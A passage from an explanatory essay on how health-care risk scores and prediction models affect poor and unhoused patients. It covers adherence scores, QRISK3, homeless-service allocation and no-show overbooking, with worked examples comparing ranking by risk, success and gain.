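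An early product of this type was the Medication Adherence Score, which ran from 0 to 500. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, launched it in June 2011. *Keeping Score on How You Take Your Medicine* (Parker-Pope, 2011) reported that a drug benefit manager had supplied the refill records of nearly 600,000 anonymous patients with diabetes, heart disease or asthma. FICO looked for publicly available facts that distinguished patients who refilled their prescriptions from those who did not. The risk of nonadherence was higher among people who had recently moved or changed jobs, lived alone or had no car. The score also used home ownership. The finished score required no medical history, so FICO could calculate it without the patient's knowledge.

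FICO (2011) advertised the score to doctors, health care organisations, drug benefit managers and drug companies' marketing departments as a way to tailor messages and support programmes to each patient. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs predict medication adherence with patient scores*, a score of 400 or more indicated strong adherence, and patients with 200 or less might need reminder calls. FICO expected to produce 10 million scores within a year. Its spokesman said in Fox Business' *New Score Predicts Whether You Will Really Take Your Medication* that contracts barred customers from using the score for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price).

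Consumer Watchdog's *Tracking, for Profit, Whether You Take Your Drugs* objected that patients could not see or contest their scores. The campaign group also feared that insurers would use low scores to refuse treatment, even to people who simply could not afford their drugs, but it gave no example of a refusal.

What little is known about later use comes mostly from a patient column, *FICO Enters Healthcare Arena with Treatment Adherence Scores* (Kolaczkowski, 2016). Kolaczkowski asked FICO what became of the scores, and a representative told her that the company had been helping Medicare providers and insurers predict adherence for at least five years. By this account, each customer ran its own health data through the software, so scores had no standard meaning across customers. Kolaczkowski could not find out which companies were using it or what they did with the results. Whether a FICO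 score ever changed anyone's treatment is unclear.

### Inside the Barcelona score

In *Development and Validation of a Risk Score for Predicting Non-Adherence*, Acin, Luque and colleagues (2023) published every weight in their risk score, whereas FICO kept its formula secret. The score estimates the chance that a patient starting HIV treatment at a Barcelona hospital will be nonadherent. The researchers used the records of 349 patients and classed 104 as nonadherent because these patients had taken less than 90% of their medicine, had stopped taking it for more than a week or had stopped coming to the clinic for unknown reasons.

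The score comes from logistic regression, which finds the weights that best match the recorded outcomes. Each of the seven predictors is a yes-or-no question.

| Predictor | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Patient denies HIV or rejects the treatment or health system | 2.402 | 21 |
| At least two missed appointments before treatment | 2.352 | 21 |
| Language or cultural barrier | 2.007 | 18 |
| Heavy drinking | 1.710 | 15 |
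| Unstable housing | 1.135 | 10 |
| Cocaine or heroin use | 0.899 | 8 |
| Severe mental illness | 0.743 | 7 |

To get a probability, one adds the weights of all the "yes" answers to a starting value of −2.739 and converts the total:

probability of nonadherence = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A patient with none of the seven predictors has a total of −2.739 and a probability of about 6%. Unstable housing alone raises the probability to 17%, and unstable housing together with missed appointments raises it to 68%. The points are a simpler version for use in a clinic. The seven weights add up to 11.248, and each predictor's points are its weight as a percentage of that sum. Housing gets 1.135 / 11.248, or 10 points.

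The researchers then chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups, 26.3 points, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%. Unstable housing alone can't put a patient over the cut-off, but a patient who also needs a translator has 28 points and counts as high-risk, even if she doesn't drink and has never missed an appointment. The definition of unstable housing is broad, covering both people living on the street and those who spend a large part of their income on rent.

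The 10 points probably understate the role of housing. In the original data, 71% of patients with unstable housing were nonadherent, compared with 19% of the others, so their odds of nonadherence were about ten times as high. After adjustment for the other six predictors, the odds were only three times as high. The weights of those predictors, probably including missed appointments, account for much of the difference. If a woman missed two visits because she had no phone and the clinic's letters went to an old address, her score includes 10 points for unstable housing and another 21 for the missed visits that resulted from it.

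Acin and colleagues call their strongest predictor "prejudgment by patient", meaning that the patient openly denied that HIV exists or that the treatment or the health system works. Staff decided which remarks counted, without a standard questionnaire. Only 13 of the 349 patients met the description, so the predictor's weight is very uncertain. The confidence interval for its effect on the odds runs from about 2 times to 68 times.

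The score did well on 225 patients who started treatment later at the same hospital. It flagged 87% of those who were nonadherent and 14% of those who were adherent. Nearly a quarter of the patients it flagged were adherent. Results may be worse at other hospitals. Of the 78 nonadherent patients, 34 had stopped coming to the clinic, which earlier missed appointments unsurprisingly predict. The researchers intended the score to identify patients for closer monitoring and simpler pills, and they did not propose withholding treatment from anyone.

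### How much accuracy the social data add

Researchers usually use the C statistic to measure how well a model distinguishes patients who have an outcome from those who don't. *Observing versus Predicting* (Franklin, Shrank and colleagues, 2016) explains it as the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The Barcelona score had a C statistic of 0.91, but models that predict other outcomes from social data usually do much worse.

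The gain from adding social data can be small, as two models from the University of Florida show. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the records of 6,207 patients to predict death or another admission for heart failure within six months. They built one model for patients whose hearts pump weakly and another for patients whose hearts pump with normal strength but do not fill properly. They started with clinical data, then added personal circumstances that software had extracted from the patients' notes, and then county-level data.

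| Data used | C statistic, normal pumping | C statistic, weak pumping |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical only | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| Clinical and personal circumstances | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| Clinical, personal and county | 0.603 | 0.641 |

With all the social data included, the first model ranked about 17 more pairs correctly per 1,000, and the second about 4 more. In each model, one of the two additions made the ranking slightly worse. Yeh and colleagues did not test whether any of these differences could be due to chance, and the test group for the first model had fewer than 300 patients.

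Even so, financial hardship was the second most influential predictor in both models. The likely explanation is that the clinical data already carried much of the same information. Emergency visits and past admissions reflect poverty as well as illness, so a model that also has data on hardship can shift some weight onto it without ranking patients much better. (For the same reason, deleting income from a model leaves proxies for it behind.)

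*Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* tested how well a model could predict hospitalization from social data without clinical data. The researchers took a model developed for people with diabetes and applied it to 17,857 general patients, using only age, sex, race and ten social predictors such as housing, food and employment. Before retraining, the model reached a C statistic of about 0.4, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. After the researchers retrained it on 70% of the new patients, it reached 0.671 on the rest.

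Poor data may have limited the model's performance. Housing status was unknown for 37% of the patients, and drug use was unknown for all of them. The records showed financial constraints for 93%, compared with 36% in the Indianapolis survey, and listed 99.9% as paying for their own care. These figures probably reflect how staff or software filled in the fields more than they reflect the patients' circumstances. The researchers kept "unknown" as a separate category, so the model may also have learned from whether anyone had asked for the information.

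Patients' early refills can predict whether they will keep taking a drug much better than data about where they live. Franklin and colleagues followed 77,703 older Americans who had started statins, which lower cholesterol. Among patients whose first prescription lasted 30 days or less, a model using clinical and demographic data predicted adherence after the third month with a C statistic of 0.600. Adding 208 variables about the patient's postcode area raised it to 0.604. A model that used only refills in the first three months reached 0.786. If a drug can be stopped and restarted, a clinic could therefore begin treatment and see whether the patient keeps taking it, but a transplant team does not have that option.

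A small gain in the C statistic can hide a large effect on poor patients. In the hypothetical clinic with 950 tenants and 50 shelter residents, a model without housing data gives everybody an estimate of 79%, and its C statistic is 0.5. Adding a variable that identifies the shelter residents raises the C statistic to only about 0.53, because most pairs consist of two tenants, who still get the same estimate. Yet the estimate for every shelter resident falls from 79% to 60%. The housing variable would determine who gets the last available place, although a developer looking at the C statistic might conclude that it hardly matters.

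### A group's rate and one person's outcome

The hospitalisation model separated groups of patients fairly well. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 15.1% went into hospital within a year, compared with 0.9% of the lowest-scoring tenth. These results could help a health system plan where to send social workers.

The model was much less informative about any one patient. At the cut-off the researchers preferred, it flagged 671 of the 5,355 patients in the test group, of whom about 71 went into hospital. It missed roughly two thirds of the patients who went into hospital. A lower cut-off would have caught 90% of those patients, but it would have flagged 3,559 people, or two thirds of the test group.

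Even a well-calibrated model can be this uninformative about individuals. Staff make an error when they turn a 10% risk into a label such as "high-risk" or "nonadherent" and treat it as a fact about the person. In Barcelona, 22 of the 75 patients with unstable housing took their drugs properly, and no one could have identified those 22 in advance from their housing.

### What poverty means depends on the target

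Poverty can raise or lower a prediction, depending on the outcome the developers chose. Poor patients tend to look unreliable if the model predicts prescription refills, and ill if it predicts hospital admission. If it predicts the cost of care, they can look healthy, because people who can't get to a doctor don't incur the cost of a visit. The same missed visits might therefore keep a woman living in a shelter out of a support programme, because her predicted costs are low, and deny her a treatment, because her predicted chance of success is low.

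The standard example of the cost problem is the American algorithm mentioned earlier, which selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the hospital automatically considered the top 3% for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

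The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. The researchers calculated that if the programme had admitted equally sick patients regardless of race, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

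All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty contributed through barriers such as transport and competing demands from work and childcare. They also point to distrust and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The study compared patients by race, not income, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from poverty alone. When the researchers and the software's manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

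Developers have since become more alert to the problem. Yeh and colleagues describe the danger of using cost as a proxy for need, and they checked how often their models failed to flag patients who later died or returned to hospital. Among patients whose hearts pumped normally, the model missed Black patients less often than White ones. Among those whose hearts pumped weakly, it missed Hispanic patients more often. Adjustments brought the rates closer together but made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The hospitalisation study made similar checks and reported that its best model treated the groups almost equally. But at the cut-off used for that comparison, the model missed about 99% of the patients in each group who went into hospital.

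Both teams compared patients by race and sex, and the hospitalisation team also compared them by age. Neither reported whether its model missed more homeless patients than housed ones, or more poor patients than rich ones, although both had data on housing or money.

Both also chose targets that depend partly on access to care. A hospital admission is a better sign of illness than a bill, but a patient still has to reach the hospital and be admitted. The heart-failure models' data on deaths came only from the university health system's own records, which probably missed people who died elsewhere. If a woman left the hospital and died in a shelter across town, the models could have learned from her record as if she had stayed well.

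## From a predicted outcome to a decision about who is treated

The hypothetical clinic's estimates, 80% for the tenant and 60% for the woman in the shelter, aren't enough to decide who should get the last place, because they don't show how each patient would do without the treatment. The clinic also has to decide what it wants to achieve with the place. The woman's housing status can move her up or down the list, depending on the rule the clinic adopts.

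Ranking by risk prioritizes the patients who would do worst without treatment. Ranking by success prioritizes those who would do best with treatment, and ranking by gain prioritizes those whose chances treatment would improve the most.

### A hundred courses for two hundred patients

Suppose a clinic has 100 courses of a treatment, and 100 housed and 100 unhoused patients want it. All the figures are invented.

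| | Housed | Unhoused |
|---|---|---|
| Do well untreated | 60% | 30% |
| Do well treated | 80% | 55% |
| Risk if untreated | 40% | 70% |
| Gain from treatment | 20 points | 25 points |

If nobody is treated, 60 housed and 30 unhoused patients do well, for a total of 90. If the clinic gives every course to the unhoused patients, 55 of them do well, along with 60 of the untreated housed patients, for a total of 115. If it gives every course to the housed patients, 80 of them do well, along with 30 of the untreated unhoused patients, for a total of 110.

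Risk ranking and gain ranking both give the courses to the unhoused patients. Success ranking gives them to the housed patients, because 80% of housed patients do well with treatment, compared with 55% of unhoused patients. Five fewer people do well under success ranking than under the other two, because 60% of housed patients would have done well without treatment.

A hospital can end up ranking patients by their predicted success with treatment without deciding to, because its records of past treatment contain the 80% and 55% success rates. It has the 60% and 30% rates without treatment only if someone also followed similar untreated patients.

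### When barriers reduce the gain

Suppose that worse problems with transport, storage and missed messages cut the success rate of treatment among unhoused patients from 55% to 45%, and nothing else changes. Their gain falls to 15 points, below the 20 points for housed patients. Treating the unhoused patients now produces 45 + 60 = 105 good outcomes, against 110 for treating the housed. Gain ranking and success ranking now both put housed patients first, and only risk ranking still favors the unhoused.

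A clinic that stops there assumes that the way it usually delivers treatment can't change. If it could raise the 45% to 70% by paying for transport, storage and a visiting nurse, the gain for an unhoused patient would be 40 percentage points.

| Who gets the courses | Treated patients who do well | Untreated patients who do well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housed | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Unhoused, original barriers | 55 | 60 | 115 |
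| Unhoused, worse barriers | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Unhoused, worse barriers with support | 70 | 60 | 130 |

The total of 130 assumes that the support is free. If the clinic must pay for it from the same budget, it can buy fewer courses. Suppose a course costs $1,000 and the clinic has $100,000. With support at $250 a patient, it can treat and support 80 unhoused patients. Each of them adds 0.40 good outcomes on average to the 90 that would occur anyway, so the total is 90 + 0.40 × 80 = 122. With support at $1,000 a patient, the clinic can treat only 50, and the total is 110, the same as for treating 100 housed patients without support. Treating the unhoused patients therefore produces more good outcomes as long as support costs less per patient than the course.

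That threshold depends heavily on how well the support works. Assuming a rise from 45% to 70% is generous, since it puts unhoused patients well above the 55% they had before the barriers got worse. If support only brought them back to 55%, each supported course would add 0.25 good outcomes, and the clinic would have to treat more than 80 patients to beat 110. Support could then use no more than a fifth of the budget.

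In practice, support varies at least this much. In the Vancouver trial, a flat with a visiting team greatly improved adherence to antipsychotics, but a hotel room with a pharmacy in the building made no clear difference. Both kinds of housing probably cost far more than taxi fares and a locked cupboard, so a clinic would need to know which of these forms of support its patients lack.

For some treatments, such as transplants of donated organs, a hospital can't use the money saved on support to provide more courses. The relevant comparison is then 130 against 110, along with whatever else the support money could have paid for.

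### What the arithmetic depends on

The result is sensitive to the untreated rates, which are the figures a hospital is least likely to have. An error of a few points in an unmeasured rate could decide which group gets the treatment. In the original example, if 55% of housed patients did well untreated instead of 60%, both groups would gain 25 points and they would rank equally by gain. At 50%, the housed patients would rank first.

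The example also treats everyone in a group as identical. In the case with worse barriers, unhoused patients gain 15 points on average, but suppose half of them have somewhere to keep medicines and gain 26 points, while the other half gain 4. A clinic that could tell them apart would treat the 50 unhoused patients who gain 26 points and 50 housed patients, who gain 20. The total would be 90 + 13 + 10 = 113, which is better than treating only housed patients. With only a yes-or-no entry for housing, the clinic could not tell which unhoused patients would gain more and would leave all 100 untreated.

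Finally, the totals count every good outcome equally, whoever has it. Whether a good outcome should count for more when the patient started worse off is a moral question that can't be resolved by calculation. The totals also ignore effects on other people, though curing one patient of an infectious disease may protect several others.

### Deprivation in the British heart-risk score

For some treatments, deprivation already raises a patient's priority. QRISK3 estimates the chance that someone will develop heart disease or have a stroke within ten years, and British doctors use it to decide whom to offer statins. It is a form of risk ranking with a fixed cut-off. The quality standard published by NICE, *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025), ties treatment to a ten-year risk of 10% or more. (NICE issues guidance for the health service in England.)

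Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, built the score from the records of 7.9 million patients. One of its predictors is the Townsend score for the patient's neighbourhood, which is higher in more deprived areas. With the other predictors held constant, a five-point rise (about one and a half standard deviations) multiplies the rate of new disease by 1.47 in women and 1.18 in men at the study's average age, about 43. If a woman of that age would otherwise have a 7% risk, living in a neighbourhood that scores five points higher would raise it to about 10%, enough to reach the cut-off. A man's risk would rise from 7% to about 8%.

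*Myocardial fibrosis and tissue alterations predict cardiovascular outcomes in chronic kidney disease* explains that the Townsend score combines rates of unemployment, overcrowding, car ownership and home ownership. Because QRISK3 uses this score, a doctor is more likely to offer medicine to a patient who lives among people without cars, whereas FICO's adherence score rated a patient without a car as less likely to take it.

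Risk ranking works reasonably well for statins because people at higher risk gain more from them. According to NICE estimates reported by Pulse Today, taking a statin for ten years prevents heart disease or a stroke in about 20 of every 1,000 people with a 5% risk, 40 with a 10% risk and 70 with a 20% risk. This is because the drug prevents roughly the same proportion of cases in each group, between 35% and 40%.

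The estimates apply to people who take the drug. If patients in deprived areas were much less likely to take it, their advantage would shrink. In the example above, a 40% reduction lowers risk by about 4 percentage points for the woman at 10% risk and 2.8 points for the woman at 7%. The gains would be equal only if women in the deprived area were about 30% less likely to take the drug. A difference that large seems unlikely, because Franklin and colleagues found that postcode data barely helped predict which older Americans would keep taking statins, although British patients may differ.

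Leaving deprivation out of a heart-risk score would lower the priority of poor patients. *Socioeconomic Deprivation* compared three scores in 15,506 people. ASSIGN, a Scottish score that includes deprivation, predicted that 8.4% of the most deprived group would have a cardiovascular event, and 9.1% did. That difference could have been due to chance. The two scores that omitted deprivation, one European and one American, significantly underestimated the group's risk. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* argues that omitting deprivation may widen inequalities.

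Deprivation may still not count towards treatment for the most deprived people. The QRISK3 study excluded 31,433 patients who had no Townsend score. According to the paper, such patients usually live in newly built houses or have no permanent home. The score is based on a patient's neighbourhood, so it can't be looked up for someone who sleeps in a car.

Doctors still use the 10% cut-off. In October 2025 NICE removed a reference to the online version of the QRISK3 calculator from its guideline because health professionals should not use that version for direct patient care, according to NICE's *Update information*.

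### Lotteries for scarce Covid drugs

A hospital can also take deprivation into account without using it to predict anything. In 2020, when the antiviral drug remdesivir was scarce, the hospital group UPMC in Pittsburgh used a weighted lottery to decide which Covid patients would get it. Under a model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, patients from the most deprived 30% of neighbourhoods had 1.25 times the ordinary chance of winning. If the ordinary chance was 25%, theirs was about 31%. Essential workers got the same increase. Patients whom doctors expected to die within a year from another illness had half the ordinary chance.

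The extra weight for deprivation was meant to offset the pandemic's heavier toll on poor communities, and did not depend on any estimate of how well patients from those communities would respond. The lower weight for patients close to death was based on a forecast, so the lottery's weights reflected both fairness and how much life the drug could save.

A weight of 1.25 is also modest. The woman in the shelter would still lose most such lotteries. A strict ranking might guarantee her the drug if it were by risk, or rule her out if it were by success. But such a lottery needs a measure of deprivation, and the policy used the Area Deprivation Index. Petterson's analysis of the index implies that a poor tenant in a district with expensive houses might get no extra chance.

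Such lotteries last only as long as the shortage. The US government stopped rationing remdesivir at the end of September 2020, after supply caught up with demand.

### Finding homeless patients for housing support

Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, has used housing data to find people for extra help. Connecticut's CHESS programme helped chronically ill people who had been homeless to find and keep a home. The Connecticut Department of Social Services' *CHESS Initiative Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes how the state planned to choose them. Each month, a contractor would match Medicaid claims against shelter records to find members who had stayed in a shelter within the past 90 days. Applicants had to be adults with a diagnosis of mental illness or a substance use disorder, need help with at least two everyday tasks, such as managing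 medicines or getting around, and score at least 4 on an index that adds up serious illnesses. The state expected to serve 850 people over three years.

These criteria select mainly by risk. The department wanted to reach people likely to be hospitalized unnecessarily or to get sicker because they lacked stable housing. It also hoped to save money, since many of them had run up large hospital bills. The match would miss people who slept outdoors and avoided shelters, although they could apply on their own.

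In *Mitigating racial bias in health care algorithms*, Noam, Schmutte and colleagues (2024) describe adjusting an algorithm that selected homeless Medicaid members with chronic illnesses for housing support. Using data on 3,465 people, they changed the inputs and reviewed the results with a range of interested groups until the algorithm selected people from different racial and ethnic groups at equal rates. This was almost certainly the CHESS algorithm, because Noam worked in Connecticut for Carelon Behavioral Health, whose Connecticut branch administered CHESS, according to CSH's *Medicaid and Housing Related Services*.

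Equal selection rates are useful, but they don't show whether the programme chose the people it could help most. CHESS began in 2022 and ended on 15 August 2026, when its Medicaid authorisation expired, according to the department's *Connecticut Housing Engagement and Support Services (CHESS) Initiative* (2026) page.

California has developed a tool in which even a prediction of nonadherence can raise a patient's priority. DHCS's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025), from the state's health care department, describes an algorithm that sorts Medicaid members into tiers of risk. One part is meant to identify members who have known health risks but will probably not engage with the care that doctors recommend. Most risk models would miss these members because they flag only people who already use a lot of care. In July 2025 the state had not decided whether to adopt the tool formally. The developers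 of both this tool and the Barcelona score for HIV patients treated a forecast of a poor outcome as a reason to offer help.

### High risk and no measurable gain

Choosing people at high risk makes sense only if the programme can lower their risk. A trial in Camden, a poor city in New Jersey, shows how badly a programme can fail to do this. A coalition of local health organisations looked for patients who kept returning to hospital and had both medical and social problems. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home after they left hospital, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

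Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group had been readmitted to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the usual-care group. The adjusted estimate was an increase of 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +8 points.

The programme had identified high-risk patients correctly, since more than 60% of those under usual care returned to hospital. But the estimated average gain was close to zero. The programme may still have had a modest benefit overall, or have helped some patients but not others.

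Without the usual-care group, the programme would have looked like a success. Every patient had been in hospital at least once in the six months before the admission at which they joined, as the programme required. In the six months afterwards, 62% of the programme group were in hospital again, an apparent fall of 38 percentage points, but the figure for the usual-care group fell by almost the same amount. Patients chosen during an unusually bad period tend to do better in the next one, with or without help. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make any programme that selects people by their recent hospital use look more effective than it is.

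A statin prevents a similar share of heart disease at each level of risk, so doctors can use a patient's risk as a rough guide to how much the drug will help. By contrast, a care team may be able to do little about the reasons that some patients return to hospital, such as advanced illness or the lack of an affordable home. A high score for one of these patients is accurate but of little help in deciding where the hospital's staff would do the most good.

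### Assigning homeless families to services

Researchers working on homelessness have tried to estimate the gain directly. Homeless services range from a few nights in a shelter to long-term rent support with a case manager, and a family that does badly in one may do well in another. In *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) asked how much better a city could do by using a model to match families to services.

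The researchers used records from St. Louis for 2007–2014, when providers served eligible households in the order they came. For each of about 10,000 households, a model estimated the chance of needing homeless services again within two years under each type of service. The researchers then simulated 166 weeks of allocation, assigning households to the available places each week to minimize the expected number of returns.

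The model predicted 2,855 returns under the providers' actual assignments, close to the 2,765 that occurred. Under the simulated assignments, it predicted 2,611, which is 244 fewer than its prediction for the actual assignments and 154 fewer than the number that occurred.

Although the new assignment improved the overall result, it raised the predicted chance of returning for 21% of households. The number of places stayed the same, so moving one family into a better service meant moving another out of it. The researchers then added a rule that no household's predicted chance could rise by more than five percentage points. This changed the total number of returns only slightly, so in this case, at least, a city could protect individual families from large losses and keep most of the overall improvement.

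These gains have only been simulated, and the estimates may be too high. Caseworkers did not assign services at random, and they may have considered things about a family that never entered the records. If they sent families with supportive relatives to short-term housing, the model's estimate of the housing's benefit could include the effect of the relatives' help. Choosing the assignments with the best predicted outcomes also favours those whose predictions are too optimistic by chance. A trial that randomly assigned some families to services would be a better test.

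The choice of outcome is less of a problem here than in many hospital datasets. The records included calls to a central hotline, so a family that asked for help and got none still counted as having returned. But a family that moved away or gave up asking would look like a success.

Los Angeles has a much larger shortage. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of homeless people in the county at more than 75,000 in 2024, against about 28,600 places in permanent housing, many of them already occupied. Case managers have relied on a questionnaire that asks about matters such as disabilities and past housing, and scores people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. People who score 8 or more get priority for permanent housing with support, those who score 4 to 7 are directed to a short-term rent subsidy,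 and those with lower scores get only services.

This method ranks people by risk, and Tang and colleagues object that the cut-offs were not based on what the housing achieved. The people with the highest scores may not be the ones who gain most from the most intensive support. The cut-offs also don't change with the number of places, so there may be too few places for everyone who qualifies.

They propose assigning each person on the waiting list to the place where their expected outcome, minus a "price" for the place, is highest. The price, which no one pays, is roughly what the place could have achieved for somebody else, so it is high for housing that is scarce and useful to many people. The same logic applies to the support budget in the invented clinic, where $250 spent on a nurse's visits would have paid for a quarter of another patient's course.

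In the researchers' simulations, the new rule raised the rate at which people left homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year. Black residents of Los Angeles got housing at the same rate as other groups but returned to homelessness more often after receiving permanent housing with support. Ranking people by predicted success would therefore tend to lower their priority. When the researchers required equal allocation or equal outcomes across racial groups, the overall result was only slightly worse.

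### Which rule people choose

In an online experiment using the St. Louis data, members of the public chose which of two homeless households should get a single place in transitional housing, which offers a stable home and other support for an extended period. The other household would go to an emergency shelter. For each household, participants saw whether the predicted chance of needing homeless services again was low, medium or high, both with transitional housing and with only the shelter.

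Of 179 people who received no instructions about whom to favour, 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted outcome in housing (success ranking), and 67 consistently chose the one at greater risk in the shelter (risk ranking). The other 18 followed neither pattern.

The experiment could not measure how many people would have preferred gain ranking, because its three risk labels (high, medium and low) were too coarse. Suppose one household would go from high risk in the shelter to medium risk in housing, and another from medium to low. Risk ranking favours the first household and success ranking the second, but gain ranking ties them because each improves by one step. Real families with the same labels could gain very different amounts.

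Seeing predictions also changed what people chose. Almost two thirds of participants who had seen predicted outcomes in an earlier task favoured the household with the better outcome, compared with about a third of those who had not. The participants were lay people recruited online, and caseworkers or doctors might respond differently. But if they respond the same way, a hospital that shows staff a patient's predicted chance of success may push them towards ranking patients by that chance, even if its written policy is to treat the patients at greatest risk first.

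## Missed appointments: overbooking patients or helping them attend

A clinic that expects a patient to miss her appointment can book someone else into the same slot, or it can phone her and ask what would help her come. If she is likely to miss the visit because she has no transport or can't take time off work, double-booking adds to her difficulties, while a phone call may reduce them.

Clinics need some way to respond to missed appointments. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, reports that patients worldwide miss an average of 23% of appointments without notice, with rates from 13% in Oceania to 43% in Africa. Each missed appointment leaves a doctor idle while other patients wait weeks for a visit.

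### Predicting a no-show

A no-show model estimates the probability that a patient will miss an appointment without cancelling it. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes one that researchers built to improve overbooking at a network of rural clinics in Wisconsin. They used data on 1.26 million appointments from 2021, including each patient's age, insurance and booking. Patients missed 6% of all appointments, but 7.7% of those booked more than 60 days ahead. People in their twenties missed 11.8%, and people over 60 missed 2.9%. The model's C statistic was 0.83.

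Past attendance is usually a strong predictor of missed appointments. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, reports that studies repeatedly find that earlier no-shows predict later ones, and that distance from the clinic and type of insurance are also common predictors. Models in daily use can be much weaker than the one in Wisconsin. Flagel cites a large American health system whose model had a C statistic of 0.646 on normal days and did worse in severe weather.

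Some models also overestimate the risk of a missed appointment for the patients they rate as highest-risk, as *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* found in primary care. An overestimate wastes a few minutes of staff time if the clinic uses the score to decide whom to phone, but if the clinic uses it to double-book, two patients can turn up for the same slot.

### Who waits when a clinic overbooks

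*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. The scheduling software searches for the timetable with the lowest "schedule cost", a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. In the example, that timetable gives one slot to the two patients least likely to attend and the following slot to the next least likely.

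To see why, suppose two of the patients have a 90% chance of coming, the other three have a 60% chance, and everyone who comes is on time.

| Slot | Booked | Chance of coming | Average wait for a patient who comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | One patient | 90% | None |
| 9:30 | Two patients | 60% each | 9 minutes |
| 10:00 | One patient | 60% | 11 minutes |
| 10:30 | One patient | 90% | 6 minutes |

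If a patient comes at 9:30, there is a 60% chance that the other patient booked for that time comes too. One of them must then wait 30 minutes, so the average wait for a patient who comes at 9:30 is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 minutes. The 10:00 patient waits if both of them came (36% of the time), and the last patient waits only if all three of the others after 9:00 came (22%). Total waiting averages about 23 minutes a session. If the clinic instead double-booked the two reliable patients at 9:30, both would come 81% of the time and total waiting would average about 48 minutes. There is therefore a good reason for the software to double-book the unreliable patients.

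But the delay falls on patients with high-risk scores who attend anyway, such as a woman who found childcare and took two buses. She waits because others with similar records usually miss their appointments. If she is paid by the hour, she may also lose wages.

In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2019, final version 2021), Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied this effect with data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*. With standard scheduling methods, Black patients in the data waited about 30% longer than other patients. This gap was measured at one clinic, and the gap elsewhere would depend on how much attendance differs between groups and how heavily the clinic overbooks.

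The comparison was by race, not income, although Shanklin and colleagues trace much of the difference in attendance to poverty. More direct evidence comes from a children's hospital in Toronto, where *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* found that no-shows and waits of more than an hour were associated with income. It didn't test whether overbooking caused the long waits.

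### Changing what the software minimises

Samorani's team tried four ways of reducing the gap, and Shanklin and colleagues report how each compared with the standard method.

| Change to the software | Gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted risk | None | 14% |
| Leave socioeconomic data out of the predictions | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
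| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Leaving out postcode, marital status and employment failed to close the gap because the model still used each patient's history of no-shows, which correlated with race.

The most successful change kept the same predictions but altered how the software counts waiting time. The standard version counts every patient's waiting time equally. The revised version counts only the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, so giving that group the worst slots no longer reduces the waiting time it counts. Somebody still has to take those slots, so other patients presumably wait a little longer.

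Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, said in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) that the standard systems penalise Black patients for socioeconomic problems outside their control. The release also suggests applying the method to socioeconomic groups. A clinic would then need to know which of its patients are poor, and many clinics' records are too incomplete to show this. The version that protects whoever is expected to wait longest doesn't need this data, but it left a gap of 8%. Samorani and colleagues judged that it failed to combine fairness with efficiency.

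*Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software that learns a booking policy by trial and error. Flagel concludes that health systems have mostly used no-show predictions to manage capacity, and that these predictions have done little to change attendance unless someone used them to help the patient.

### The model supplied with the records

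Some clinics buy a no-show model with their record system rather than build their own. Epic, whose records cover more than 45% of Americans, supplies one. In January 2020, Sara Murray and two colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a critique of Epic's model, which they had examined before introducing it at their own clinics.

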